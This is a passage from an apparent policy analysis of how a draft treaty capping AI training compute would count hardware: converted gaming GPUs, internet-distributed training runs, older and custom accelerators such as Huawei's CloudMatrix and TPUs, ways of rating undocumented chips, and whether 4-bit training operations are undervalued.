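The factories mostly change the cards' shape. A retail 4090 is too thick to pack closely, and its fans blow hot air around inside the case. The new boards are thinner and have a cooler that pushes the air out of the back. TechPowerUp describes converted 5090 Ds that also have the power connector at the rear. Some workshops also add memory. Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers* describes 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes, twice the original amount. A treaty that exempted cards with little memory would therefore rely on a feature of the circuit board that a workshop can change. Nvidia itself sells the 5090's chip with 96 gigabytes in the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card.

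How useful these machines are is less certain. AI Business reports that the buyers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had failed to stockpile better chips, and quotes Nvidia as calling the practice "not a viable way" to build AI clusters. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but its data-centre customers do pay far more for H100s even when gaming cards are available. The *Financial Times*'s sources also considered the 4090 D too weak to train language models. That is hard to reconcile with the card's specifications, since it has 89 per cent of the 4090's TPP and the same memory, and so can train anything a 4090 can, only slightly more slowly.

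The cards in the Tech Critter story were for sale because Chinese data centres had too little work for them. Usage was below 20 per cent, and the owners could recover their money faster by selling the cards than by renting them out. An inspector who had counted the cards in a data centre would then have had to find them again among many separate buyers.

### Whether scattered cards can train a large model

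A single consumer graphics card cannot train a large model in any reasonable time, but a capacity limit is harder to enforce if thousands of owners can train one together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, distinguishes this community training from runs that large companies spread over several of their own data centres. Only community training is likely to involve gaming cards.

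The obvious obstacle is bandwidth. In the simplest method, every machine holds a copy of the model, trains on its own examples and exchanges adjustments with the others after each batch. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data.

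A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the waiting by letting each machine work through as many as 500 batches before it exchanges anything, with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also send the adjustments in fewer bits, or send only the largest ones. These methods make training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as many operations as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

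Three runs show what developers have achieved so far:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Connection | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes | About 8 minutes of exchange for every 38 of training | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | On average 17 participants, each with at least 8 B200s | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 4.8 × 10²³ |
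| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 60 contributors' cards at a time, mostly gaming cards, plus the operator's machines | At least 200 megabits per second down, median 703 | 3.1 × 10²² |

The largest of these runs used data-centre chips throughout. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent only 70 seconds exchanging data after every 20 minutes of training, and that the model performs about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B of 2023 on several standard tests. A server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so under the MIRI draft each participant would have had to declare that server even if it had never joined the run. Another run, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, used about 2.9 × 10²³ operations and accepted only approved participants. By the 16-byte rule, training a model of that size takes 640 gigabytes of memory,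 which suggests that this run also used data-centre machines.

Pluralis-8B is the main test of training on gaming cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how the company Pluralis trained the model in 40 days in May and June 2026. The team split it into seven consecutive stages so that no card had to hold all of it. Each batch of text passed through cards holding each stage in order, and the corrections travelled back along the same path. The team compressed the data sent between stages about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, cards holding the same stage averaged 5 per cent of their parameters in the background, so no card had to wait. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the training error stayed close to that of a reference run in one place. The system produced 63 per cent as much training per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s.

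This is an achievement, but the participants were not typical gamers. Of the 330 contributing machines, 55 per cent had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times more than a gaming PC, so many were probably servers. The operator also supplied 44 machines of its own, including all those that held the first or last stage. It controlled who could join through a central service, which checked each machine's hardware and software and turned away two-thirds of the 612 would-be contributors, mostly because the run was full.

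All four runs exceeded 10²² operations, the level at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring, but none reached 10²⁴, where its ban begins. Covenant-72B used almost half that amount. Pluralis-8B used about 3 per cent of it, and at the same speed would have needed another three and a half years to reach the ban threshold. If speed rose in proportion to the number of machines, about 370 machines like those in the Pluralis run could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year.

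Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the largest scale, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough hardware for that this decade. The biggest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the operations used to train the largest models of 2025. This gap is reassuring for a law aimed at the largest models, but much less so for a treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, because that limit is several hundred times below what those models used. Epoch AI estimates that internet training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. A run with slightly more than twice as many operations as Covenant-72B would exceed the limit.

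Gathering the machines would be harder in secret. Pluralis recruited strangers and published the state of the run on a website, which anyone enforcing a treaty could also have read. Open projects can attract enough volunteers. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, enough in principle to perform 10²⁴ operations in five days, though its tasks needed far less communication than training does. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* mentions Salad, a company with more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active on its network each day. Salad rents these GPUs to customers, so the owners don't have to know what their cards are working on.

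Renting may suit the later stages of training best. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and separate machines can do it and send back only text. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way for INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI. This is post-training, which the MIRI draft caps at a lower level, 10²³ operations.

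### Households and warehouses

One contributor to MIRI's treaty material said in an online discussion that powerful desktop GPUs, at least those Nvidia markets for AI, would probably count as AI chips under the treaty. These GPUs are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures. The contributor thought banning the best consumer cards would be "not so bad", while banning laptops would be very costly or impossible, but held these opinions weakly and wanted a technical body to decide.

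A critic in the same discussion objected that the treaty's supporters had compared the H100 with consumer CPUs, which made it look thousands of times more powerful than any home hardware. Gaming GPUs are a fairer comparison, since their owners would be affected by the prohibition first. Another objection was that the H100's main advantage is its memory, 80 gigabytes against 16 for the mid-priced RTX 5080, so comparing only arithmetic speed overstates the danger of gaming cards. That is true of a single card. But the Pluralis run shows that developers can divide a model among small cards, and the 48-gigabyte conversions narrow the memory gap.

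If gaming cards counted as AI chips, Article VI would require governments to track the production and sale of millions of them. The draft's limits on designing faster AI chips would, as worded, also cover the next generation of gaming hardware, which Scher and colleagues do not intend for now. A family would not have to register a PC with one RTX 5090, which is far below the cap of 16 H100-equivalents, but a gaming café would have to register once it had 38 of these cards. If better algorithms forced the cap down to 0.6 of an H100 after three years, a single PC with two RTX 4090s would exceed it.

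Leaving gaming cards out would be worse. At launch prices, a buyer with $2 million could put a thousand RTX 5090s in a warehouse, equal to 423 H100s by TPP, and would not have to declare any of them. At a fifth of their peak FP16 speed, about the share that the Pluralis run achieved over the internet, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in 138 days. The privately owned stock is also large. Every million RTX 4090s adds up to about 334,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for the largest data centres at the end of 2025, although no one could use more than a small part of that stock on one model.

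A treaty could count gaming cards towards a cluster's capacity and still exempt sales of single cards from tracking. MIRI's sister draft moves towards this by asking governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. If that threshold applies to each order, governments would try to monitor purchases of a thousand gaming cards but not of one or two. The drafters expect few unregistered chips to remain once governments have catalogued the large clusters. That is plausible for H100s, but most gaming cards have never been in a large cluster, and new sales records would not include the cards people already own.

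## Older accelerators and custom chips

New sales records would also miss the accelerators that data centres bought before Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022. Nvidia's V100 dates from 2017 and its A100 from 2020. Both are slow by current standards, but an owner can compensate by using more of them.

### How many old chips equal sixteen H100s

Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. The A100's TPP is 4,992. The MIRI draft's cap is 253,440, so it takes 127 V100s or 51 A100s to exceed it.

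| | V100 (32 GB) | A100 (80 GB) | H100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 rate (trillion operations/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 4,992 | 15,830 |
| Chips needed to exceed 253,440 TPP | 127 | 51 | 17 |
| Chips needed to exceed 1,280 GB | 41 | 17 | 17 |
| Rated power per chip (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Power of the chips that exceed the TPP cap (kW) | 38 | 20 | 12 |

Unlike a limit on each chip, a limit on the sum treats these clusters alike. The V100 meets none of the four tests in the October 2023 export rule, because its TPP is too low for two of them and its performance density is too low for the other two. But Summit, the fastest supercomputer in the world when it opened in 2018, had 27,648 V100s. At half of peak speed, they could have performed 10²⁴ FP16 operations in less than a week. The leading AI supercomputers have doubled in performance every nine months, according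 to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so newer machines soon outpaced Summit. Even so, Summit had more than two hundred times the computing power of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared.

Old chips just under the cap are somewhat less worrying than new ones. The V100's matrix units have no 8-bit mode, so at half of peak speed, 126 V100s would need the full four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 16 H100s using FP8 would need two.

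The memory test is much stricter on old chips than on new ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that dense FP16 speed doubles every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth each take more than three years to double. An old chip therefore has a lot of memory for its speed. Forty-one V100s together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory but the arithmetic speed of only five H100s. The test makes sense for catching clusters that could hold a large model, but it would also require a university to move six old servers into a monitored facility.

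### Energy, space and the size of the old stock

A V100 uses more than three times as much energy per operation as an H100. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments. On that basis, 127 V100s need about 76 kilowatts and 17 H100s about 24. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $67,000 a year for the V100s and $21,000 for the H100s. The V100s also need sixteen eight-chip servers, while the H100s need three.

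For a company that rents out computing, those costs are a good reason to scrap V100s. They would matter much less to a buyer who could not get H100s. The extra electricity costs $46,000 a year, so the $500,000 price of sixteen H100s would cover more than ten years of it. A treaty that required registration only for new chips would also make old ones more valuable. Software support is a further drawback, since Nvidia dropped the V100 from its CUDA programming tools with version 13 in 2025, although older versions still work.

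Epoch AI, which has the best available breakdown by generation, estimates that at the end of 2024 Volta chips (the V100's generation) could perform a total of 8.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and Ampere chips (the A100's) 8.2 × 10²⁰. Together they equal about 910,000 H100s, enough for 57,000 clusters at the MIRI cap. The Volta figure is a quarter lower than in 2022, presumably because the estimate accounts for retired chips.

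These chips provide a small and shrinking share of total AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, and the old Nvidia stock was less than 5 per cent of that. But the old chips are hard to locate. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey, found 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, compared with 460,904 GPUs of the H100's generation. If all the Ampere computing power in Epoch AI's estimate came from A100s, there would be 2.6 million of them, and the tracked clusters would contain under 2 per cent.

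### CloudMatrix 384

A manufacturer can also combine weaker chips on purpose. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators into one system. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate its speed at 300,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. They compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 newer and much faster GPUs in one rack. The table adds TPP to the specifications that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists for the two systems:

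| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| TPP of each | 12,500 | 40,000 |
| TPP of the system | 4.8 million | 2.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 303 | 182 |
| Memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 |
| Power per H100-equivalent (kW) | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |

One 910C has less than a third of the TPP of one of Nvidia's GPUs and 79 per cent of the TPP of an H100. A treaty that counted only chips at least as fast as the H100 would count none of the system's 384 chips. Yet the system has two-thirds more computing capacity than Nvidia's system and could perform 10²⁴ operations in 77 days at half its peak speed. Twenty-one of its accelerators are enough to exceed the TPP cap in the MIRI draft, and 11 are enough to exceed the memory limit.

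Large numbers of slow chips are useful only if they can exchange data quickly, and Huawei spent heavily on the network that connects its chips. Four of the CloudMatrix384's sixteen racks contain only switches, and Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Huawei's own account of the system, that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent below bandwidth inside one. A collection of second-hand V100s with the same total TPP has no such network, so the TPP figure overstates what its owner could do with it.

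The drawback of this approach is its electricity use. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix uses about $490,000 of electricity a year, while enough of Nvidia's racks to match its speed would use $210,000. Patel and colleagues argue that this matters little in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the US grid has in total, but is short of advanced chips. Energy costs would therefore hardly deter a state in that position from evading a treaty this way, though inspectors could look for the system's 559-kilowatt load.

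China as a whole has not made up the difference by using more chips. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, gives a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

The 910C could also be counted as either one chip or two. *StrataCL* (2026) describes each package as containing two dies, each with 24 AI cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Huawei advertises 384 processors, but when Zuo and colleagues divide a model among them, they assign work to each die separately, as if there were 768. A per-chip threshold could give different results for the package and the die, although the total computing power is the same either way.

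### TPUs and Trainium

Custom chips are now too large a part of the market for a definition to treat them as exceptions. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those TPUs have the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than twice that of the stock of older Nvidia chips.

A definition limited to GPUs would miss every TPU, but one covering chips "designed primarily for AI" would include them. Instead of a single label, the 2022 export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security used an open-ended list that included GPUs, TPUs, "text processors" and application-specific chips.

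The number in the name of a group of Google's TPUs is not always the number of chips. A "v4-8" group contains four chips with two cores each, whereas a "v6e-8" group contains eight chips. An inspector who took the number for a chip count would count twice as many chips as the v4-8 group has. Speed varies even more between generations. Epoch AI rates one seventh-generation TPU at about 2.3 H100s, so seven of them exceed the MIRI cap.

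Amazon sells computing on two lines of its own chips, Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference, which means running finished models. The phrase "primarily for AI" covers both. A treaty limited to training chips might leave out Inferentia if it followed Amazon's distinction, even though the first-generation Trainium and second-generation Inferentia use the same type of core and have the same peak speed, 190 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Such a treaty might instead include Meta's chips because their name, Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, mentions training, although Reuther and colleagues describe both generations as focused on inference.

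### A chip as large as a wafer

Manufacturers normally make dozens of large chips on one silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras, a US company, leaves the wafer whole and sells it as a single processor with 900,000 cores. Although this processor isn't a GPU, it fits the MIRI draft's definition because it is an integrated circuit designed primarily for AI. A rule that exempted owners of fewer than ten chips would also exempt someone who owned nine of these wafer-sized processors.

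Cerebras advertises a peak of 125,000 trillion operations per second for one wafer. If those were all dense FP16 operations, the wafer would equal 126 H100s. But the hardware can skip zeros, and TPP counts only dense operations, so the wafer's TPP can't be calculated from the advertised peak alone. If the dense rate were an eighth of that peak, the wafer would score 250,000, just under the MIRI cap, and an owner would have to declare two wafers but not one.

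The memory test would help little here. The wafer has only 44 gigabytes of memory, all of it on the silicon, so a cluster would need 30 wafers to exceed 1,280 gigabytes. For large models, Cerebras keeps the parameters in a separate memory unit and streams them to the wafer. The draft does not make clear whether that unit counts as "accelerator memory".

### Chips that only run models

Inference-only chips cannot train models, so there seems to be little reason for a treaty limiting the training of new models to count them. Such a chip may run a company's customer-service system for as long as it is in use.

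Few of these chips are physically incapable of training, because the backward pass consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass. When a chip is bad at training, the reason is usually its memory. Groq's first chip, for example, performs up to 750 trillion INT8 operations per second but has only 230 megabytes of memory. That is enough for 230 million parameters at one byte each, but only 14 million at the 16 bytes each that training needs, so training even a billion-parameter model would take 70 chips. It would be awkward and slow, though perhaps not impossible.

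Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer generates ten equally long attempts at a problem for each one used in training, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77 per cent. Inference-only chips could do that share of the work.

For these reasons, the MIRI draft is probably right to include inference in its definition of AI chips. However, the cap would then cover many systems whose owners never train anything. Holding a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits takes at least 305 of Groq's chips, which together have the TPP of 115 H100s, based on the Groq chips' INT8 rate. Owners of such inference-only systems could reasonably ask for lighter monitoring than training clusters get.

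TPP is also a poor guide to how useful such hardware is in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Process node is a poor guide too. Reuther and colleagues note that Groq's 12-nanometre chip often outperforms accelerators made on newer processes.

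### Chips with the model built in

A few designers go further and build a model's parameters into the circuits. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, presented such a chip in early 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the company reported about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 272 trillion operations per second.

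A formula based on multiply-accumulate units might count none on a chip with fixed weights, or parameters. When one of the two numbers being multiplied never changes, the designer can replace the multiplier with fixed wiring and a few adders. The 2022 export rule counted 2N − 1 operations for N inputs, and it counted a weight as an input only if the weight was modifiable. A unit that combined 1,000 signals with 1,000 modifiable weights scored 3,999 operations. With fixed weights, the same unit scored 1,999 for the same result.

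A low score is defensible for a limit on training because nobody can train the parameters built into the chip. The chip could still generate examples for training another model, but they would only be as good as the model it contains. The chip is also inflexible. Reuther and colleagues see few chips designed around one application for this reason, since a redesign takes months, while a programmer can change the code on a GPU in seconds or minutes.

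A rule about models suits chips with a built-in model better than a rule about speed. A chip containing a legal model is little more than a fast copy of that model. If the model is illegal, inspectors would have to destroy the chip, because the owner cannot delete the model from it. Factories would therefore need to know which model a design contains before making the chip.

### Rating a chip that has no data sheet

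Most of the scores above depend on the manufacturer's published figures. The 2022 export rule formally used a chip's theoretical maximum, but the figure came from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. This works for companies that publish figures to attract customers, including Google and Amazon, which rent their chips to others. A company that makes chips only for its own data centres has no need to publish figures, and the rule didn't specify what to assume without them.

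Reuther and colleagues plot only chips with publicly announced figures and list several whose figures they are still waiting for, including Baidu's third-generation Kunlun and Tesla's next self-driving computer. Even a published figure may be too vague to use. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) gives the system's FP16 speed only as "hundreds of PFLOPs" (hundreds of thousands of trillions of operations per second). If that means anything from 200 to 900, the MIRI cap could allow an owner as few as 6 or as many as 30 of the 910C chips. Huawei officials declined to give more details at the Shanghai exhibition where the company showed the system, according to TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests*.

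The export rules have an entry for custom chips whose function is unknown to their manufacturer. It covers those with more than 144 terminals or a typical signal delay below 0.4 nanoseconds, both of which an engineer can measure. Modern accelerators have thousands of terminals, so they would all meet the first criterion, but so would many ordinary processors. The entry belongs to a lower tier of controls, where covering too many chips does less harm than it would in a treaty.

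**Design disclosure** would give the most exact answer. A manufacturer would tell inspectors how many multiply-accumulates the chip can perform in each clock cycle and how fast the clock runs. For the H100 in FP16:

270,336 multiply-accumulates per cycle × 2 × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989 trillion operations per second

Inspectors would have to protect valuable trade secrets and rely on the manufacturer's honesty. Clock speed is the weakest part of the calculation, since an owner with good cooling may be able to raise it after the inspection. A design may also include circuits that the manufacturer has declared disabled but could enable later.

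**Inspecting the die and package** checks some of this independently. A laboratory opens a sample, measures the silicon and counts the repeated blocks of circuits under a microscope. The results can contradict the public record. Reuther and colleagues report that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes the Ascend 910B and 910C, but according to Patel and colleagues, every sample that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained contained dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Both may be partly right, because SMIC was expanding its production.

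However, a microscope does not show a chip's clock speed, and area alone is a rough guide to performance. Nvidia's H100 and RTX 4090 use closely related manufacturing processes, yet the H100 has more than twice the TPP per square millimetre. The laboratory also destroys the chip it examines, so it has to assume that the other chips are the same.

Benchmark tests measure what a chip actually does, so their results are hard to dispute, but a chip can easily score below its full capability. Zuo and colleagues report that each 910C in the CloudMatrix processes 6,688 tokens of input per second when running DeepSeek-R1, a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, the chip performs at least 495 trillion operations per second. The test ran in INT8, so multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 3,960, below the export threshold of 4,800.

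The same document gives the chip's efficiency as 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of capacity. Dividing 6,688 tokens per second by 4.45 gives a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 12,000. That is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 12,500 and three times the score from the test. Inspectors would get nearer to the peak by timing large matrix multiplications in every format the chip supports, but they can never be sure that better software wouldn't make the chip faster.

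A manufacturer could also design a chip to detect the test and slow down. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that detected one kind of cryptocurrency mining and halved their speed at it to keep the cards available for gamers. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

Foundry records are better for counting chips than for rating them. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and their records list the designs, the customers and the number of wafers. Without these records, outsiders have to rely on company accounts and press reports. Epoch AI's chip sales estimates are mostly given as ranges that span a factor of about two. Epoch is least confident about its estimates for Trainium, where much of the evidence is indirect.

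But the customer in the records may not be the final user. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei, which US sanctions barred from using TSMC, obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. They estimate that TSMC supplied 2.9 million Ascend dies in all, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The 910Cs alone would equal about 830,000 H100s. TSMC's records would have listed the wafers but not Huawei's name, and investigators made the connection by opening finished chips. A foundry outside the treaty would not have to show its records.

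## Low-precision and sparse arithmetic

How much training a set of chips can do depends partly on how many bits the developer uses for each number, so an inspector who knows exactly which chips an owner has can still misjudge it. The MIRI draft counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one when it rates hardware, but as a whole operation when it adds up the compute used in a training run. Experiments since 2024 give a rough idea of which value is more accurate.

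### From sixteen bits to eight

Developers test a short format by training the same model twice, once in that format and once in BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but fewer significant digits than FP16. They compare the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Closing even a one per cent gap can take a lot of extra training, because loss falls slowly as computing grows.

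In 2024, DeepSeek trained a large model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens with most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format. The attention steps, the output layer and the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) stayed in formats with more bits. DeepSeek reported in its technical report that, on two smaller test models, the loss with FP8 was within 0.25 per cent of the loss with BF16, a 16-bit format. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) described 8-bit training as widely adopted.

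### Training in four bits

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The numbers in a model vary far more than that, so developers divide them into small blocks and store a scale factor with each block. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share a scale factor that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale factor. Each scale factor takes 8 bits, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number, although it is called a 4-bit format.

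In its 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with a model trained in FP8, not BF16. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62 per cent. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding, which the team suspected was noise.

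Getting this far took several precautions, and the loss got worse when the team removed any one of them:

- About 16 per cent of the linear layers, which do most of the multiplying, stayed in BF16. Most of these were at the end of the network.
- A random Hadamard transform mixed neighbouring numbers before rounding, so that one very large number didn't squash the rest of its block towards zero. The mixing cancels out in the final product.
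- Gradients, the numbers that tell the model how to adjust, went through stochastic rounding. A value of 2.3 becomes 3 with a probability of 30 per cent and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out.
- Each square of 16 by 16 parameters shared one scale factor, which gave the forward and backward passes the same rounded values.

The attention calculations and embeddings also used more bits, and the main copy of the parameters stayed in FP32. An adjustment to a parameter is usually much smaller than the gap between neighboring FP4 values, so rounding would erase most adjustments in a 4-bit copy.

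Nvidia has since used the format to train much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a training run on 25 trillion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what Nvidia believes is the largest 4-bit training run so far, on 20 trillion tokens and with about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The Ultra run is more than six times the size at which the MIRI draft bans training.

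The team took copies of Ultra at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued each one in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap below 0.4 per cent. Nobody trained a second Ultra in BF16 for comparison, and the gap probably understates the quality lost to 4-bit training because each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits. Nvidia says, however, that switching to BF16 recovers most of the lost quality.

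Training also broke down twice, with the loss suddenly rising. The team traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. They never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens, and shortened the planned run. Switching to BF16 did not fix the second failure, so the 4-bit multiplications were probably not its main cause.

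The best full-length comparison with BF16 is on a smaller scale. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15 per cent of the layers in BF16. The gap was just under 1.2 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81 per cent for one with 30 billion, about 3 billion of them active per token. When they put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

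*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also moves the attention calculations and the optimizer's records to 4 bits, but its largest model has only 3 billion parameters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD tested the industry-standard MXFP4 format on a 20-billion-parameter model in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*.

| 4-bit training run | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens | Loss above the baseline |
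|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion (all) | 10 trillion | Slightly over 1.5%, against FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | Under 0.4%, in short comparisons |
| Nvidia and partners, October 2026 | 8 billion (all) | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Nvidia and partners, October 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| Full-Stack FP4 | 3 billion (all) | 64 billion | 0.84% |
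| AMD, October 2026 | 20 billion (3.6 billion) | 2.1 billion | 0.2% |

The AMD team simulated 4-bit arithmetic by rounding numbers to FP4 and then multiplying them in a format with more bits. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study of 4-bit training for Huawei's chips, used the same method. This method shows how rounding affects a model, but it doesn't save time.

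Nvidia's GB200 chips multiply four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and its GB300 chips six times as fast. A GB200 therefore has the same TPP in both formats, but a GB300 has a TPP 50 per cent higher in FP4. When formats give different scores, the 2023 BIS rule uses the highest, but the MIRI draft does not specify which to use. If an owner of GB300s could use the lower FP16 score, a cluster at the cap, running at half its peak speed, would perform 10²⁴ 4-bit operations in eight months instead of a year.

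### What a 4-bit operation is worth

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits and looked for a rule that would predict the loss. They found that a model with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model:

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ γ))³

γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because rounding affects the parameters, the intermediate results and the attention step separately. The paper measures training compute as the number of operations weighted by bit length, as in TPP, and divided by 16. For a given amount of compute, the best precision was 7 to 8 bits.

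That optimum is enough to work out γ. At the best bit length, one per cent more bits must add one per cent to the effective parameters, which happens when bits ÷ γ is about 1.9. If the optimum is 7.5 bits, γ is about 3.9. A 4-bit model then needs about 3.7 times as many parameters as a 16-bit one to be equally effective, and so 3.7 times as many operations per token:

| Bit length | Weight in TPP | Value of one operation under the 2024 law |
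|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

By this estimate, TPP's weight for 4-bit arithmetic is almost exactly right, and its weight for 8-bit arithmetic is too low. But the estimate comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Kumar and colleagues caution that the fitted numbers matter less than the general trend.

The later experiments point to a much higher value. Comparing them requires converting each gap in loss into an amount of computing. Under a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, loss is proportional to computing to the power of −0.05, so Ultra's gap of 0.4 per cent is worth about 8 per cent of the computing. The "Chinchilla" law of 2022, on which Kumar and colleagues build, has a floor that loss can approach but never reach. Each improvement takes more computing near the floor, so the same gap is worth about 25 per cent. For the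 8-billion-parameter model, which has a gap of 1.2 per cent, the two laws give 21 and 35 per cent.

So an operation in these mostly 4-bit runs is worth 65 to 92 per cent of a 16-bit operation. The range is wide because the scaling laws give different estimates, but even 65 per cent is more than twice the operation's weight in TPP.

Wang and colleagues measured the value of a 4-bit operation more directly and got a still higher figure. Their 4-bit (MXFP4) model needed 5 per cent more training steps than the BF16 model to reach the same loss, which makes each 4-bit operation worth about 95 per cent of a BF16 one. However, they checked the loss only every 768 steps. BF16 reached the target at the twentieth check and MXFP4 at the twenty-first, so the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 10 per cent. The run was also very short. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking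 of 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, about seventy times as many as this run used.

There is no sign yet that the penalty for training in FP4 instead of BF16 grows with scale. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested models of up to 124 billion parameters. In a separate series of small models, it found that the gap between the two formats shrank as compute increased but did not vanish.

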